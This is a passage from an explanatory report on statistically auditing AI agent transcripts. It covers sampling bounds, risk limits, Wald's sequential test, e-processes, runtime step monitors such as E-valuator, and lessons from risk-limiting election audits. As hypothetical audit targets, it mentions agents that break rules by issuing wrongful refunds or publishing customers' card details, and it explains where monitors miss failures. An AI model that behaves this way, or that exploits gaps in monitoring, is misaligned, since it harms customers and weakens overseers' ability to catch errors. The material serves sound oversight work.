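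A clean sample of steps gives only a loose bound on the share of bad transcripts, because each bad step could be in a different transcript. If 299 random steps are clean, the shop can rule out a bad-step rate of 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, nearly half of all transcripts could still contain one bad step. In 250 hours the shop can check 5,000 steps, which, if all are clean, rules out a bad-step rate of 0.06% and therefore a rate of 3% for transcripts containing a bad step. This bound doesn't cover transcripts that are bad only as a whole, with no single bad step. In the same hours the shop can read 500 whole transcripts, which, if all are clean, rules out a bad-transcript rate of 0.6%, counting both kinds.

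A low step rate is also easy to misread. A week in which 99.98% of agents' steps followed the rules could still include 100 bad transcripts.

### Four claims and what they cost

The shop might want to claim that few transcripts are bad, that few steps are bad, that the total harm was small, or that nothing catastrophic happened. These claims need very different samples at a 5% risk limit.

| Claim | Example | Clean reviews needed |
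|---|---|---|
| Few transcripts are bad | Fewer than 1% broke a rule | 299 whole reads |
| Few steps are bad | Fewer than 0.02% broke a rule | 14,978 step checks |
| Total harm is small | Less than 1% of refunded money went out wrongly | 299 draws, weighted by the size of the refund |
| No catastrophic step occurred | No agent published customers' card details | 9,500 whole reads |

The transcript claim suits a shop that measures results by customer, since each transcript covers one complaint. The step claim is useful for a rule about a single kind of action, especially if engineers want to know how often the agent gets that action wrong. Supporting the step claim takes more than 500 hours of review at this tolerance, even if reviewers check steps from the same transcript together.

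Neither of them limits the damage. If fewer than 100 transcripts are bad and the payment system refuses any refund above $500, wrongful refunds total less than $50,000. Without the cap, one transcript could cost more than that. Accountants address this by sampling dollars instead of documents. If every refunded dollar has the same chance of selection, a $400 refund is four times as likely to be picked as a $100 one, and the formula then bounds the share of the money that was wrongly refunded. Accountants also use the errors in a sample to estimate the total error. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatement in 50 of 1,000 items estimates $60,000 for the whole, then compares this with the largest total error that would be acceptable in the accounts.

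Harm that nobody can price is harder to account for. Srivastava breaks down the expected loss per run into the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average size of the harm. If 1% of runs fail, a fifth of the failures cost money and the average cost is $100, the shop should expect to lose $2,000 a week. Reviewing transcripts mainly helps estimate the first factor. Estimating the second requires testing whether the safeguards stop a failure when it happens. Srivastava would not put a number on damage to reputation and average it in, and a leak of private messages is probably also best left out. The shop can make a separate claim about such leaks.

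### Why sampling can't rule out one catastrophe

The catastrophic claim differs from the others because even one case is too many. If one transcript among 10,000 contains the disaster, a random sample of n misses it with probability 1 − n/10,000. Reading 500 transcripts leaves a 95% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% means reading 9,500, which takes 4,750 hours, or 19 weeks of the shop's budget for one week's transcripts. Step checks would have to cover 475,000 of the 500,000 steps to reach the same 5%. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises the disaster on sight (a later section drops that assumption). The PCAOB says that where no uncertainty is acceptable, the only alternative is to examine everything.

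Larger samples don't make the claim valid if the population grows too. Williams and colleagues concede that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million; the chance is about 10%. Kaur calculates that at a true failure rate of one in 100,000, a run of 100,000 trials will show no failures 37% of the time.

For OpenAI's guarantee, Williams and colleagues committed in advance to searching about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, with a total risk limit of 5%. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that turned up at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, which left each with a risk limit of 0.5%. The search found no new kind in GPT-5.4, so under these assumptions they could rule out any new kind with a rate of 0.00286% or more, which would produce about 20 cases in the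 sample. The all-clean formula would give 0.0004% if one case were enough to notice and there were only one kind to look for. The realistic assumptions make the bound nearly seven times weaker, and it still depends on the audit never overlooking a kind that appears at least ten times.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that the next run fails in a way nobody has seen before. They tried the method on records of real coding-agent sessions. The tester chooses a tolerance and a risk limit as usual, and a failure can count as new if the existing fixes wouldn't have dealt with it. The method suits a developer who repairs each fault as it appears, because the repaired kinds no longer count as new. However, the bound covers only how often new failures occur, and a rare one can still be catastrophic.

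Catastrophic risks are better handled outside the sample. PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't accept sampling risk, such as one large enough to exceed the tolerable error by itself, and to sample only from the rest. The shop could review every step that deletes records or sends data outside the company, if there are few enough. It could also make some disasters impossible, for example by having the server reject refunds over the limit whatever the model outputs. Srivastava gives this as an example of a checkable claim, and an engineer can test it directly by trying to get such a refund through. Both methods work only if someone has thought of the danger beforehand.

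### What a 5% risk limit means

Rivest defines a risk-limiting election audit as one that, if the reported winner is wrong, has at most a stated chance of failing to correct the result. The shop's guarantee likewise limits the chance that a bad week passes. It doesn't mean that a week that passed has a 95% chance of being fine, although people almost always want to read it that way.

Suppose there are 1,000 weeks, some bad and some good. A bad week has 100 bad transcripts out of 10,000, and a good week has only 10. The shop reads 299 transcripts each week and passes the week if all are clean. If 900 of the weeks are bad, at most 5% of those pass, which is 45. About 74 of the 100 good weeks also pass, so up to 45 of the 119 passed weeks are bad, or 38%. If only 100 of the weeks are bad, the same audit with the same risk limit passes up to 5 of them and about 665 good ones, so fewer than 1%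 of the passed weeks are bad.

The guarantee is therefore frequentist. It describes how often a procedure goes wrong over many uses, and it holds however many weeks are bad. A frequentist won't give a probability that this week is bad, because the week's transcripts are already fixed. A Bayesian will, but needs a prior, which is a judgement made before the audit of how likely each possible rate is. Rivest illustrates the Bayesian approach with three tin cans, each empty or holding a nut, but not all alike. You consider the six possible arrangements equally likely. You then shake the first can and hear a nut, which leaves three arrangements. Two of those have nuts in most of the cans, so you now put the chance of a majority at two thirds.

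For transcripts, the choice of prior can change the answer substantially. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 299 clean reads leave a 4.9% probability that the rate is above 1%. That is almost equal to the risk limit, which may be one reason people confuse the two. With the Jeffreys prior, which is also standard but gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, the probability is about 1.4%. Williams and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior so that a count of zero would not produce a forecast of zero. Neither prior describes what a team with a year of records believes about its own agents.

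Rivest thinks both approaches are useful, and considers the Bayesian one closer to how people ordinarily think about probability. When customers or a regulator will rely on the claim, the risk limit has an advantage, because the shop can't improve it by being optimistic about its own agents. The risk limit still allows some bad weeks to pass. A shop whose agents broke rules in 1% of transcripts every week would pass two or three audits a year.

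A manager deciding whether to leave the agent running needs a probability and must also weigh how bad each mistake would be. Kaur considers someone who initially thinks a bad rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5% are equally likely. Halving the odds that the rate is the bad one takes 138 clean results, and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. If wrongly approving the system would be a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying it, approval takes 915 clean results. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same standard takes 9,204, nearly every transcript the shop produces in a week.

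## Deciding when enough has been reviewed

An auditor with a tolerance of 1% and a risk limit of 5% plans to read 299 random transcripts and pass the week if all of them are clean. One is bad. An audit that allows one bad transcript needs 473 reads, so the auditor reads another 174, finds no more bad ones and passes the week. Each sample size is correct for an audit planned that way from the start, but using one after the other raises the risk of passing a week that should fail above the 5% limit.

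Suppose exactly 1% of the transcripts are bad, so the week ought to fail. The auditor can still pass it by two routes:

- All of the first 299 are clean. The probability is 0.99^299, or 4.95%.
- Exactly one of the first 299 is bad (15.0%) and the next 174 are all clean (17.4%). The probability of both is 2.6%.

The total chance of a false pass is 7.6%. If the auditor also allows an extension to 628 reads after a second bad transcript, it rises to 9.3%, and a further extension to 773 after a third raises it to 10.7%. With an endless supply of transcripts, someone who kept extending would be certain to pass eventually. The statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

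People who do this usually mean no harm. Ramdas and colleagues cite a well-known psychology experiment on "power posing", whose lead author later disowned the result. Her team tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect as they went, and she recalled that it "seemed like saving money". In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted checking their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

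Financial auditors extend samples too. Kato and Nakagawa (2026) report in *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees* that international standards let an auditor enlarge an inconclusive sample, while the manual from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, generally calls for any enlargement to be planned in advance. An early edition, *Financial Audit Manual* (2001), told auditors to consult a statistician before expanding a sample or continuing past the acceptable number of deviations. The current edition, *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), generally advises consulting a sampling specialist whenever the statistics become complex.

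Planning both stages in advance fixes the two-stage audit. The shop could read 368 transcripts and pass the week if all are clean. If exactly one is bad, it could read on to 497 and pass if it finds no more. At a 1% bad rate, the chance of passing is 2.48% by the first route and 2.52% by the second, which keeps the total just within 5%. A clean week takes 69 more reads than under the all-clean plan, but a good week with only 20 bad transcripts passes about 75% of the time instead of 55%. Reading all 497 transcripts takes 248.5 hours, just within the shop's budget.

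### Wald's test, one review at a time

A two-stage plan allows two looks at the results. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for industrial quality control that allows a look after every item, and he published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Statisticians call it the sequential probability ratio test. For the shop it works like this:

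1. Choose two bad rates to compare. One is the tolerance, 1%. The other is a reference rate that the shop would expect in a good week, say 0.2%.
2. Start a score at 1.
3. After each review, multiply the score by the probability of that result at the reference rate, divided by its probability at the tolerance.
4. Pass the week once the score reaches 1 ÷ risk limit, which is 20.

A clean review has a probability of 0.998 at the reference rate and 0.99 at the tolerance, so it multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.0081. One clean review is therefore weak evidence, but the effect compounds over many. A bad review multiplies the score by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

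| Reviews so far | Score if all were clean | Score if one was bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 373 | 20.1, pass | 4.0 |
| 500 | | 11.1 |
| 574 | | 20.1, pass |

If it finds no bad transcripts, the shop can stop after 373 reviews (ln(20) ÷ ln(0.998/0.99) = 372.2, rounded up). Each bad transcript requires about 200 more clean reviews to offset it (ln(5) ÷ ln(0.998/0.99)), regardless of when it appears.

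Wald's own version also has a lower boundary, at which the inspector stops and rejects the lot. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), he let the investigator choose both the risk of passing a bad lot and the risk of rejecting a good one. If the shop sets both at 5%, Wald's approximations put the boundaries at 19 and 1/19, and two bad transcripts in the first 36 would end the audit. The shop can leave out the lower boundary if it only wants to guarantee the risk limit, because giving up early can never cause a false pass.

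Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, among tests with the same two risks, this one needs the fewest observations on average. With both risks at 5%, a fixed sample would require 913 reads and allow up to four bad transcripts. Wald's test averages fewer than 620 reads in a week at the reference rate. But the proof covers only populations whose true rate is one of the two chosen, and the test can take much longer in a week whose rate falls between them.

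### Why the shop may look after every review

The original auditor broke the risk limit by looking at the results and deciding to go on. Wald's score allows exactly that, because it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If 1% of the transcripts are bad, the average effect of the next review on the score is

0.99 × (0.998 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1

so the score neither grows nor shrinks on average, whatever has happened so far. At a worse bad rate the average multiplier is below 1 and the game is unfavourable.

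It follows that a gambler who starts with $1, plays fair or unfavourable games and can never go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, a result Jean Ville proved in 1939 that is now known as Ville's inequality. If the gambler stops on reaching $20, the expected amount they leave with is at most the $1 they brought, because the games are never in their favour. A 10% chance of reaching $20 would alone contribute $2 to that expectation, which is impossible.

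The inequality holds at every point in the game at once, so the shop can check its score after each transcript. It can also stop when it runs out of hours and resume the following Monday. If one transcript was bad and the review budget runs out after 500 reads, the score is 11, which is fair evidence in the week's favour but not enough for the week to pass. It would pass after another 74 clean reads.

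The all-clean audit in the previous section is the same game with a reference rate of zero. Each clean review multiplies the score by 1/0.99, so the score passes 20 after 299 clean reviews. A single bad review multiplies it by zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm", because a score of zero can never recover. The auditor who extended the audit from 299 reviews to 473 already had a score of zero and in effect replaced it with a new one.

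The shop must still choose each bet before it sees the result, and it should enter results in the order it drew the transcripts. Several reviewers will be working at once, and suspicious transcripts probably take longer to judge, so a score updated as reviews finish could reach 20 before the worst cases have been judged.

### What free looks cost

Wald's running score can be checked at any time, but on a fixed budget it passes fewer good weeks than the planned two-stage audit. In a week with a true rate of 0.2%, the score reaches 20 within the shop's 500 reads only if the first 373 are all clean, which happens 47% of the time. The two-stage audit passes 75% of such weeks on the same budget. It does better because it concentrates the 5% risk on two checks, while the running score reserves some of that risk for checks beyond the shop's 500 reads. The two-stage plan is better for a shop with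 a hard weekly limit and no prospect of extra hours, while the running score suits an audit that can continue.

The results of Kato and Nakagawa's own design depend heavily on how it spreads the allowed risk over the review. They test a finite list of items, inspecting all of them if nothing is settled earlier, and use simulation to set upper and lower boundaries on the share of bad items seen so far. At each stage they choose the boundaries that let the auditor stop soonest without exceeding either risk. With the shop's rates and both risks at 5%, any bad transcript among the first 25 would fail the week, which uses up almost all of the allowance for failing good weeks. A run of 294 clean reads would pass it, which uses up nearly all of the allowance for passing bad ones. If a week's first bad transcript turned up at read 100, hardly any allowance would be left, and the week would need many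 hundreds more reads to pass. The guarantee is sound, but for rates this low the boundaries should make early stopping harder.

A week that is fairly good but not very good takes a lot of reading under any of these plans. At a true rate of almost exactly 0.5%, the gains from clean reviews and the losses from bad ones cancel out, so Wald's score doesn't tend to grow. Such a week has 50 bad transcripts, half the number that the tolerance forbids. About 15% of these weeks pass by luck after 373 clean reads, but half are still undecided after nearly 1,600 reads, or about 790 hours. At higher rates the score tends to fall, and the audit moves towards reading everything. At 0.7%, which is still within the tolerance, only about a quarter of weeks would ever reach a score of 20.

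The reference rate controls this trade-off. The risk limit holds for any reference rate below the tolerance, and a poor choice costs only time.

| Reference rate | Clean reviews needed | Extra clean reviews per bad one | True rate at which the score stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | cannot recover | above 0% |
| 0.1% | 332 | 254 | 0.39% |
| 0.2% | 373 | 200 | 0.50% |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 | 0.72% |

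A team that expects almost no bad transcripts should choose a low reference rate. A team whose agents usually break rules in 0.4% of transcripts needs a higher rate and should plan for a long audit.

### Betting without a single reference rate

Many shops won't know their usual rate, especially after a change of model. Statisticians have since generalised Wald's score so that it doesn't depend on one guess. The result, called an e-process, is a running score that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected value of at most 1 whenever one stops, under every version of the hypothesis being tested. The shop's hypothesis is that the bad rate is 1% or more, and each rate in that range is one version. Ramdas and colleagues describe the score as the smallest fortune among many gamblers, each betting against a different version. Ville's inequality applies to it unchanged.

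Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build such scores directly from bets. Written for the shop, each review multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (0.01 − X)

where X is 1 for a bad transcript and 0 for a clean one, and λ is the stake. A clean review multiplies the score by 1 + 0.01λ and a bad one by 1 − 0.99λ. (Statisticians call a score whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale, and at a bad rate of exactly 1% this is one.) With a stake of 0.808, the multipliers are 1.0081 and 0.2, which is Wald's test with a reference rate of 0.2%. With the largest possible stake, 1.0101, a bad review leaves nothing, and the shop is back to the all-clean audit.

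The stake can change between reviews, as long as it depends only on earlier results. The shop might estimate the bad rate from what it has read so far and use that as the next reference rate. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the raw estimate, because if every review so far has been clean, the estimate is zero and the shop would bet everything on the next transcript. Raising the estimate slightly avoids this.

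A simpler method is to split the starting money between several reference rates and never move it. Suppose the shop puts a third each on 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, and uses the average of the three scores. It needs 382 clean reviews to pass, only nine more than with 0.2% alone, or 606 reviews if one is bad, up from 574. Splitting the money helps in middling weeks. At a true rate of 0.5%, the average score does grow, and the audit takes at most about 2,650 reviews on average, which is still more than five weeks of the shop's budget.

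Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adjust the bets for a finite list. If the week had 100 bad transcripts and the first 300 reads found none, all 100 would be among the remaining 9,700, so each further clean read is slightly stronger evidence against there being 100. With this adjustment, and a reference of 20 bad transcripts in 10,000, the shop can stop after 366 clean reads. The adjustment saves more reads as the audit covers more of the list. Election auditors rely on the same property, as the next section explains.

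The method transfers easily to other streams of results, but the settings may not. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) uses the same formula to detect when software following an object through a video has lost it. Each frame gets a quality rating between 0 and 1, and the test raises an alert when the score reaches 1/α. The paper caps the stake at 1 ÷ (2 × tolerance), which is safe for its tolerances of 0.5 and above. At the shop's tolerance of 0.01, that cap would allow a stake of 50, and at that stake the first bad transcript would drive the score below zero, where none of the guarantees apply. The shop's cap has to stay under 1.01.

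### The same mathematics inside one transcript

So far each item in the sequence has been a transcript, and the question has been whether the week is acceptable. Similarly, when a monitor rates each step of a single run as it happens, somebody must decide when the ratings are bad enough to raise an alarm. Checking each step against a fixed standard produces too many false alarms on long runs. If each acceptable step has a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, then 39% of acceptable 50-step runs will have at least one flagged step.

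The shop drew its transcripts at random, so it could multiply together one factor for each. It can't simply do the same with steps, because the steps of a run depend on each other and mistakes tend to cluster. A valid score has to treat the ratings as one sequence in which each can depend on earlier ones.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, do this for any monitor that gives a rating after each step. They divide runs into successful ones, which end in a correct answer, and unsuccessful ones. After step t, the score is

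M_t = (probability of the ratings so far in unsuccessful runs) ÷ (probability of the same ratings in successful runs)

Ratings can take any value, so these are strictly probability densities, and the paper calls M_t a density ratio. It has the same form as Wald's score. If the run will succeed, the expected next value of M_t always equals its current value, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Among all valid scores, M_t also has the fastest-growing average logarithm on unsuccessful runs.

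Nobody knows these probabilities, so E-valuator estimates them from past runs with known outcomes. For each step number, it trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict success from the ratings so far. It converts the prediction into odds of failure, then multiplies by the overall odds of success to correct for how common failure is. Suppose 70% of past runs succeeded, but only 30% of those with ratings like the current run's did. The odds of failure are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the overall odds of success are also 0.7/0.3, so the score is 5.4. A failing run is about 5.4 times as likely as a successful one to produce these ratings.

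An estimated ratio isn't exactly a fair game, so a threshold of 20 no longer carries the same guarantee. E-valuator instead chooses its threshold from a second batch of past runs that weren't used to train the classifiers. It records the highest score each successful run in this batch reached and sets the threshold at a high percentile of those scores.

The minimum batch size comes from the formula for all-clean audits, with α, the share of successful runs that may be flagged, replacing the tolerance, and δ, the chance that the batch misleads us and the true share is higher, replacing the risk limit. With both at 5%, the batch needs 59 successful runs, and the threshold is the highest of their 59 peaks. For more than 5% of successful runs to exceed that threshold, all 59 peaks would have to fall within the lowest 95%, and the chance of this is at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 200 successful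 runs, the threshold could drop to the fifth-highest peak. With fewer than 59, E-valuator sets the threshold at infinity, so it never raises an alarm.

These two settings limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%, because the errors add. For an overall limit of 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would set α at 4.5% and δ at 0.5%, which requires 116 successful runs. If 70% of runs succeed and half of the labelled runs are used to train the classifiers, reviewers would need to label about 330 runs. In their experiments, a few hundred were enough, while 100 gave noisier results.

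### How well E-valuator worked

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three math datasets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the three agents used tools. The third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, so on half of the datasets the "steps" were lines of reasoning and not actions. E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six datasets, and it had the highest catch rate, or tied for it, among the methods that stayed within that limit.

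The comparison on HotpotQA shows what each part of the method contributes. The limit on false alarms here was 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own ratings, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold close to Ville's | 41% | 84% |
| Monitor's own ratings, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator: estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

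The calibrated threshold controls false alarms, and the ratio recovers most of the catches. But 40% is a very loose limit, since even a 5% false-alarm rate is enough to fill the shop's review hours.

E-valuator also tends to halt failing runs sooner. On MATH, with a limit of 30%, it flagged them after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Halting the flagged runs kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. This reduction in tokens is modest, but the monitors were poor to begin with. Given one successful and one failed run, they rated the successful one higher only 59% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

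This would be harder to apply in the shop than in the experiments. On MATH the agent failed 43% of the time, so a few hundred labelled runs included plenty of failures. If 1% of the shop's transcripts are bad, 330 random ones will contain about three. The classifiers would learn almost nothing about what a bad run looks like, so E-valuator would still meet its guarantee on false alarms but catch very few bad runs. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, so the shop would have to recalibrate after changing the agent's model.

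### A single threshold, and limits on misses

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the ratio is worth the extra effort. Its monitor raises an alarm the first time a rating falls below a fixed threshold, set from a calibration batch of past runs with known outcomes. One version keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration batches. A stricter version keeps it within the limit for all but a small share of batches, as E-valuator does.

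They compared both with E-valuator on MATH problems, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. They also used two collections of harmful chatbot exchanges, one of which treated each turn of conversation as a step. None of the tests involved an agent using tools.

On MATH, the strict single threshold caught about as many wrong answers as calibrated E-valuator. E-valuator did better on one of the two collections of harmful material, and the single thresholds did better on the other. The uncalibrated version of E-valuator, which uses Ville's threshold of 1/α, exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model. Sadhuka and colleagues had found similar breaches with a close variant. A team that estimates its ratio should therefore calibrate the threshold.

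The two papers report different results on speed. Schirmer and colleagues found that single thresholds raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution on MATH, while Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator was usually faster. The papers used different monitors, which probably explains some of the difference. When one low rating is already strong evidence, waiting for a pattern only delays the alarm. Schirmer and colleagues also averaged the delay only over the failures that each method caught, which makes a method look slower if it catches additional, harder cases late in the run.

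The quality of the ratings mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a purpose-built maths monitor with the Mistral model's own confidence in its words, which requires nothing extra, the catch rate fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%. The shop should therefore improve its monitor before refining its stopping rule.

The guarantees in these comparisons all limit false alarms. E-valuator tests the hypothesis that the run is good, so its 5% limits how often a good run gets flagged, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet that limit. In the weekly audit, by contrast, the hypothesis under test is that the week is bad, so the 5% limits how often a bad week passes.

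Schirmer and colleagues say that E-valuator can't guarantee anything about misses. Sadhuka and colleagues say in a footnote that it can, if the user swaps the two hypotheses. The swap is mathematically valid, but it produces a different monitor, one that treats every run as bad until its ratings provide enough evidence that it is good. Sadhuka and colleagues did not test that version. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated their single threshold to limit misses, and the miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. When they set that limit low, the false alarm rate was high, especially for Claude, most of whose answers were correct.

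A guarantee about misses has to be calibrated on bad transcripts, and the shop has few. With α and δ both at 5%, the swapped version of E-valuator needs 59 of them to set its threshold. At a bad rate of 1%, finding them by reading at random would take about 5,900 reads, nearly 12 weeks of the shop's budget. Collecting them from the monitor's flags would be much quicker, but a threshold set on bad transcripts the monitor already recognises would understate its misses.

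## What carries over from risk-limiting election audits

Election officials have a version of the shop's problem. They must decide whether to accept a machine count of far more ballots than anyone wants to recount by hand. Their best method is the risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008.

The audit starts from a reported outcome and a paper record that people trust more than the machines, usually ballots that the voters marked themselves. It then goes like this:

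1. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye.
2. They calculate how strongly the ballots read so far support the reported winner.
3. If the evidence reaches a level they fixed in advance, they stop and confirm the result.
4. If it doesn't, they draw more. If the evidence never suffices, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result if the two differ.

Officials can also stop sampling at any time and count every ballot. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) notes that anything that makes a full count more likely can't increase the risk.

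If a full hand count would show a different winner, an audit with a 5% risk limit has at least a 95% chance of reaching that full count. This guarantee holds whether the error came from a bug, fraud or a badly configured scanner, because the only randomness is in which ballots are drawn. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, adds that the audit never alters a correct outcome, since only a full count can change the reported result.

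Many older audits offer a weaker guarantee. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes an audit in Boulder County, Colorado, that aimed for a high chance of finding at least one error if the outcome was wrong. The audit found errors in some contests but had no rule for what to do next. People and scanners will always read a few ballots differently, so finding one error is little evidence that the outcome is wrong. A team that plans 299 reviews without deciding what to do if one finds a problem has made the same mistake.

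### Three designs and their sample sizes

Suppose the machines report 55% for the winner and 45% for the loser, a margin of 10%, and the risk limit is 5%. The number of ballots to check depends on how much detail the machines report.

In ballot polling, officials use only the reported totals. They draw individual ballots and see whether the winner is ahead in the sample. BRAVO, the polling method that officials have tried most, is Wald's test from the previous section, with the reported share as the reference rate and a tie as the hypothesis to reject. A ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and a ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the report is right, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

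0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) = 0.0050 per ballot

The score has to reach 20, whose logarithm is 3.0, so the audit takes about 598 ballots on average.

In batch comparison, the machines report a subtotal for each batch, such as a precinct, and officials recount whole batches. If each batch has 500 ballots and a reported count of 275 to 225, the winner leads by 50 votes per batch. At worst, all 500 ballots were for the loser, so an error in one batch can inflate the lead by at most 550 votes. For the reported winner to have lost, the errors must average at least 50 votes per batch, so at least one batch in 11 must be wrong. The chance of drawing 32 correct batches in that case is at most (10/11)^32, or 4.7%. Those 32 batches contain 16,000 ballots.

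Ballot comparison requires a cast vote record, the machine's reading of one identifiable ballot. Officials draw a ballot and check it against its record. One wrong record can inflate the lead by at most two votes, which happens when a ballot for the loser is recorded as a vote for the winner. A false margin of 10 votes per 100 ballots therefore requires at least 5 wrong records per 100. Ruling that out is the all-clean problem with a tolerance of 5%, and the formula in the section on guarantees gives 59 reviews.

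Auditors use a slightly more cautious calculation that they can do by hand. Benaloh, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *SOBA*, give a formula that, with no allowance for errors, reduces to

n = 2γ × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ margin

The factor γ is slightly above 1 and prevents one badly misread ballot from canceling all the evidence. n is 61 with the suggested γ of 1.01 and 62 with 1.02. The full formula allows for a few small discrepancies and gives n = 84.

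| Design | What the machines must report | Ballots at a 10% margin | Ballots at a 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch comparison (batches of 500) | a subtotal for each batch | 16,000 | 151,000 |
| Ballot polling | the overall totals | about 600 | about 60,000 |
| Ballot comparison, no errors found | a record of each ballot | 61 | 606 |

The figures for a 1% margin come from the same formulas, but audits of real contests can require more ballots. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, quote over 500,000 ballots for a batch comparison in Connecticut at that margin and about 1,200 for a ballot comparison. The second figure is presumably higher than the formula's result because it allows for some scanner errors.

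The individual records save so much work because they remove the noise from differences between voters' choices. In a poll of a close race, nearly half of the sampled ballots are for the loser even when the machines are perfect, so the only evidence for the outcome is a slight excess of votes for the winner. In a comparison, a ballot that matches its record is equally good evidence whether it is for the winner or the loser. If the margin is a tenth as large, a comparison needs about ten times as many ballots and a poll about a hundred times as many.

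Batch audits require more ballots because checking one subtotal means counting every ballot in it. Stark (2023) proposes that officials instead construct individual records that add up to the reported subtotals, then check single ballots against those records. For a presidential election in California, he calculates that about 70 ballots would be enough if the reported results are accurate, compared with 26,700 for batch comparison. California's wide margin is much of the reason so few ballots are needed.

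### Turning an outcome into an average

Elections use many rules for choosing a winner, and auditors used to need separate mathematics for several of them. SHANGRLA, the method in Stark's 2020 paper, reduces audits under most of these rules to one question, whether the average of a list of numbers is above 1/2.

In a contest between Alice and Bob, auditors assign 1 to each ballot for Alice, 0 to each ballot for Bob, and 1/2 to each blank or spoiled ballot. Stark calls the rule that assigns these numbers an "assorter". If ten ballots include five for Alice, three for Bob and two blanks, the average is (5 + 0 + 1)/10, or 0.6. The average is above 1/2 exactly when Alice has more votes than Bob. With more candidates, auditors write a statement that the average is above 1/2 for each pair of a reported winner and a reported loser, and the reported outcome is right if all the statements are true.

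If a measure needs more than a share f of the valid votes, a vote in favour gets 1/(2f) instead of 1. For a two-thirds majority that is 0.75. With 70% in favour and no blanks, the average is 0.525 and the measure passes.

The shop's weekly claim that fewer than 1% of transcripts are bad fits this rule, because it is equivalent to "acceptable" winning an election that requires more than 99% of the vote. An acceptable transcript scores 1/(2 × 0.99), or about 0.505, and a bad one scores 0. The shop could therefore run its audit with the free software that Stark and his collaborators wrote for elections.

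An audit of several statements can test each at the full 5% risk limit. If the outcome is wrong, at least one statement is false, and the audit can stop early only by accepting every statement, including any false ones. Likewise, a shop that passes the week only if both claims pass can test each claim at 5%. The earlier advice to split the limit applies when the shop publishes each claim separately, whatever happens to the other.

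Comparison audits fit the same framework. The auditor subtracts the number for the actual ballot from the number for its machine record. In the example with a 10% margin, the records average 0.55, so the outcome stands as long as these errors average less than 0.05. Stark stresses that no single error can be larger than a known maximum. Without that limit, one extreme item could overturn the result, and a sample would almost certainly miss it. The shop's cap on refunds sets such a limit for errors measured in money.

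### When the reported result is roughly right

BRAVO has a weakness that matters for agent audits too. Suppose the machines report 60% for the winner, but the true share is 55%. The right candidate won, so the audit ought to confirm it. Ballots now multiply the score by 1.2 or 0.8, and its logarithm changes on average by

0.55 × ln(1.2) + 0.45 × ln(0.8) = −0.0001 per ballot

so the score tends to shrink, and an unlucky audit can run all the way to a full count.

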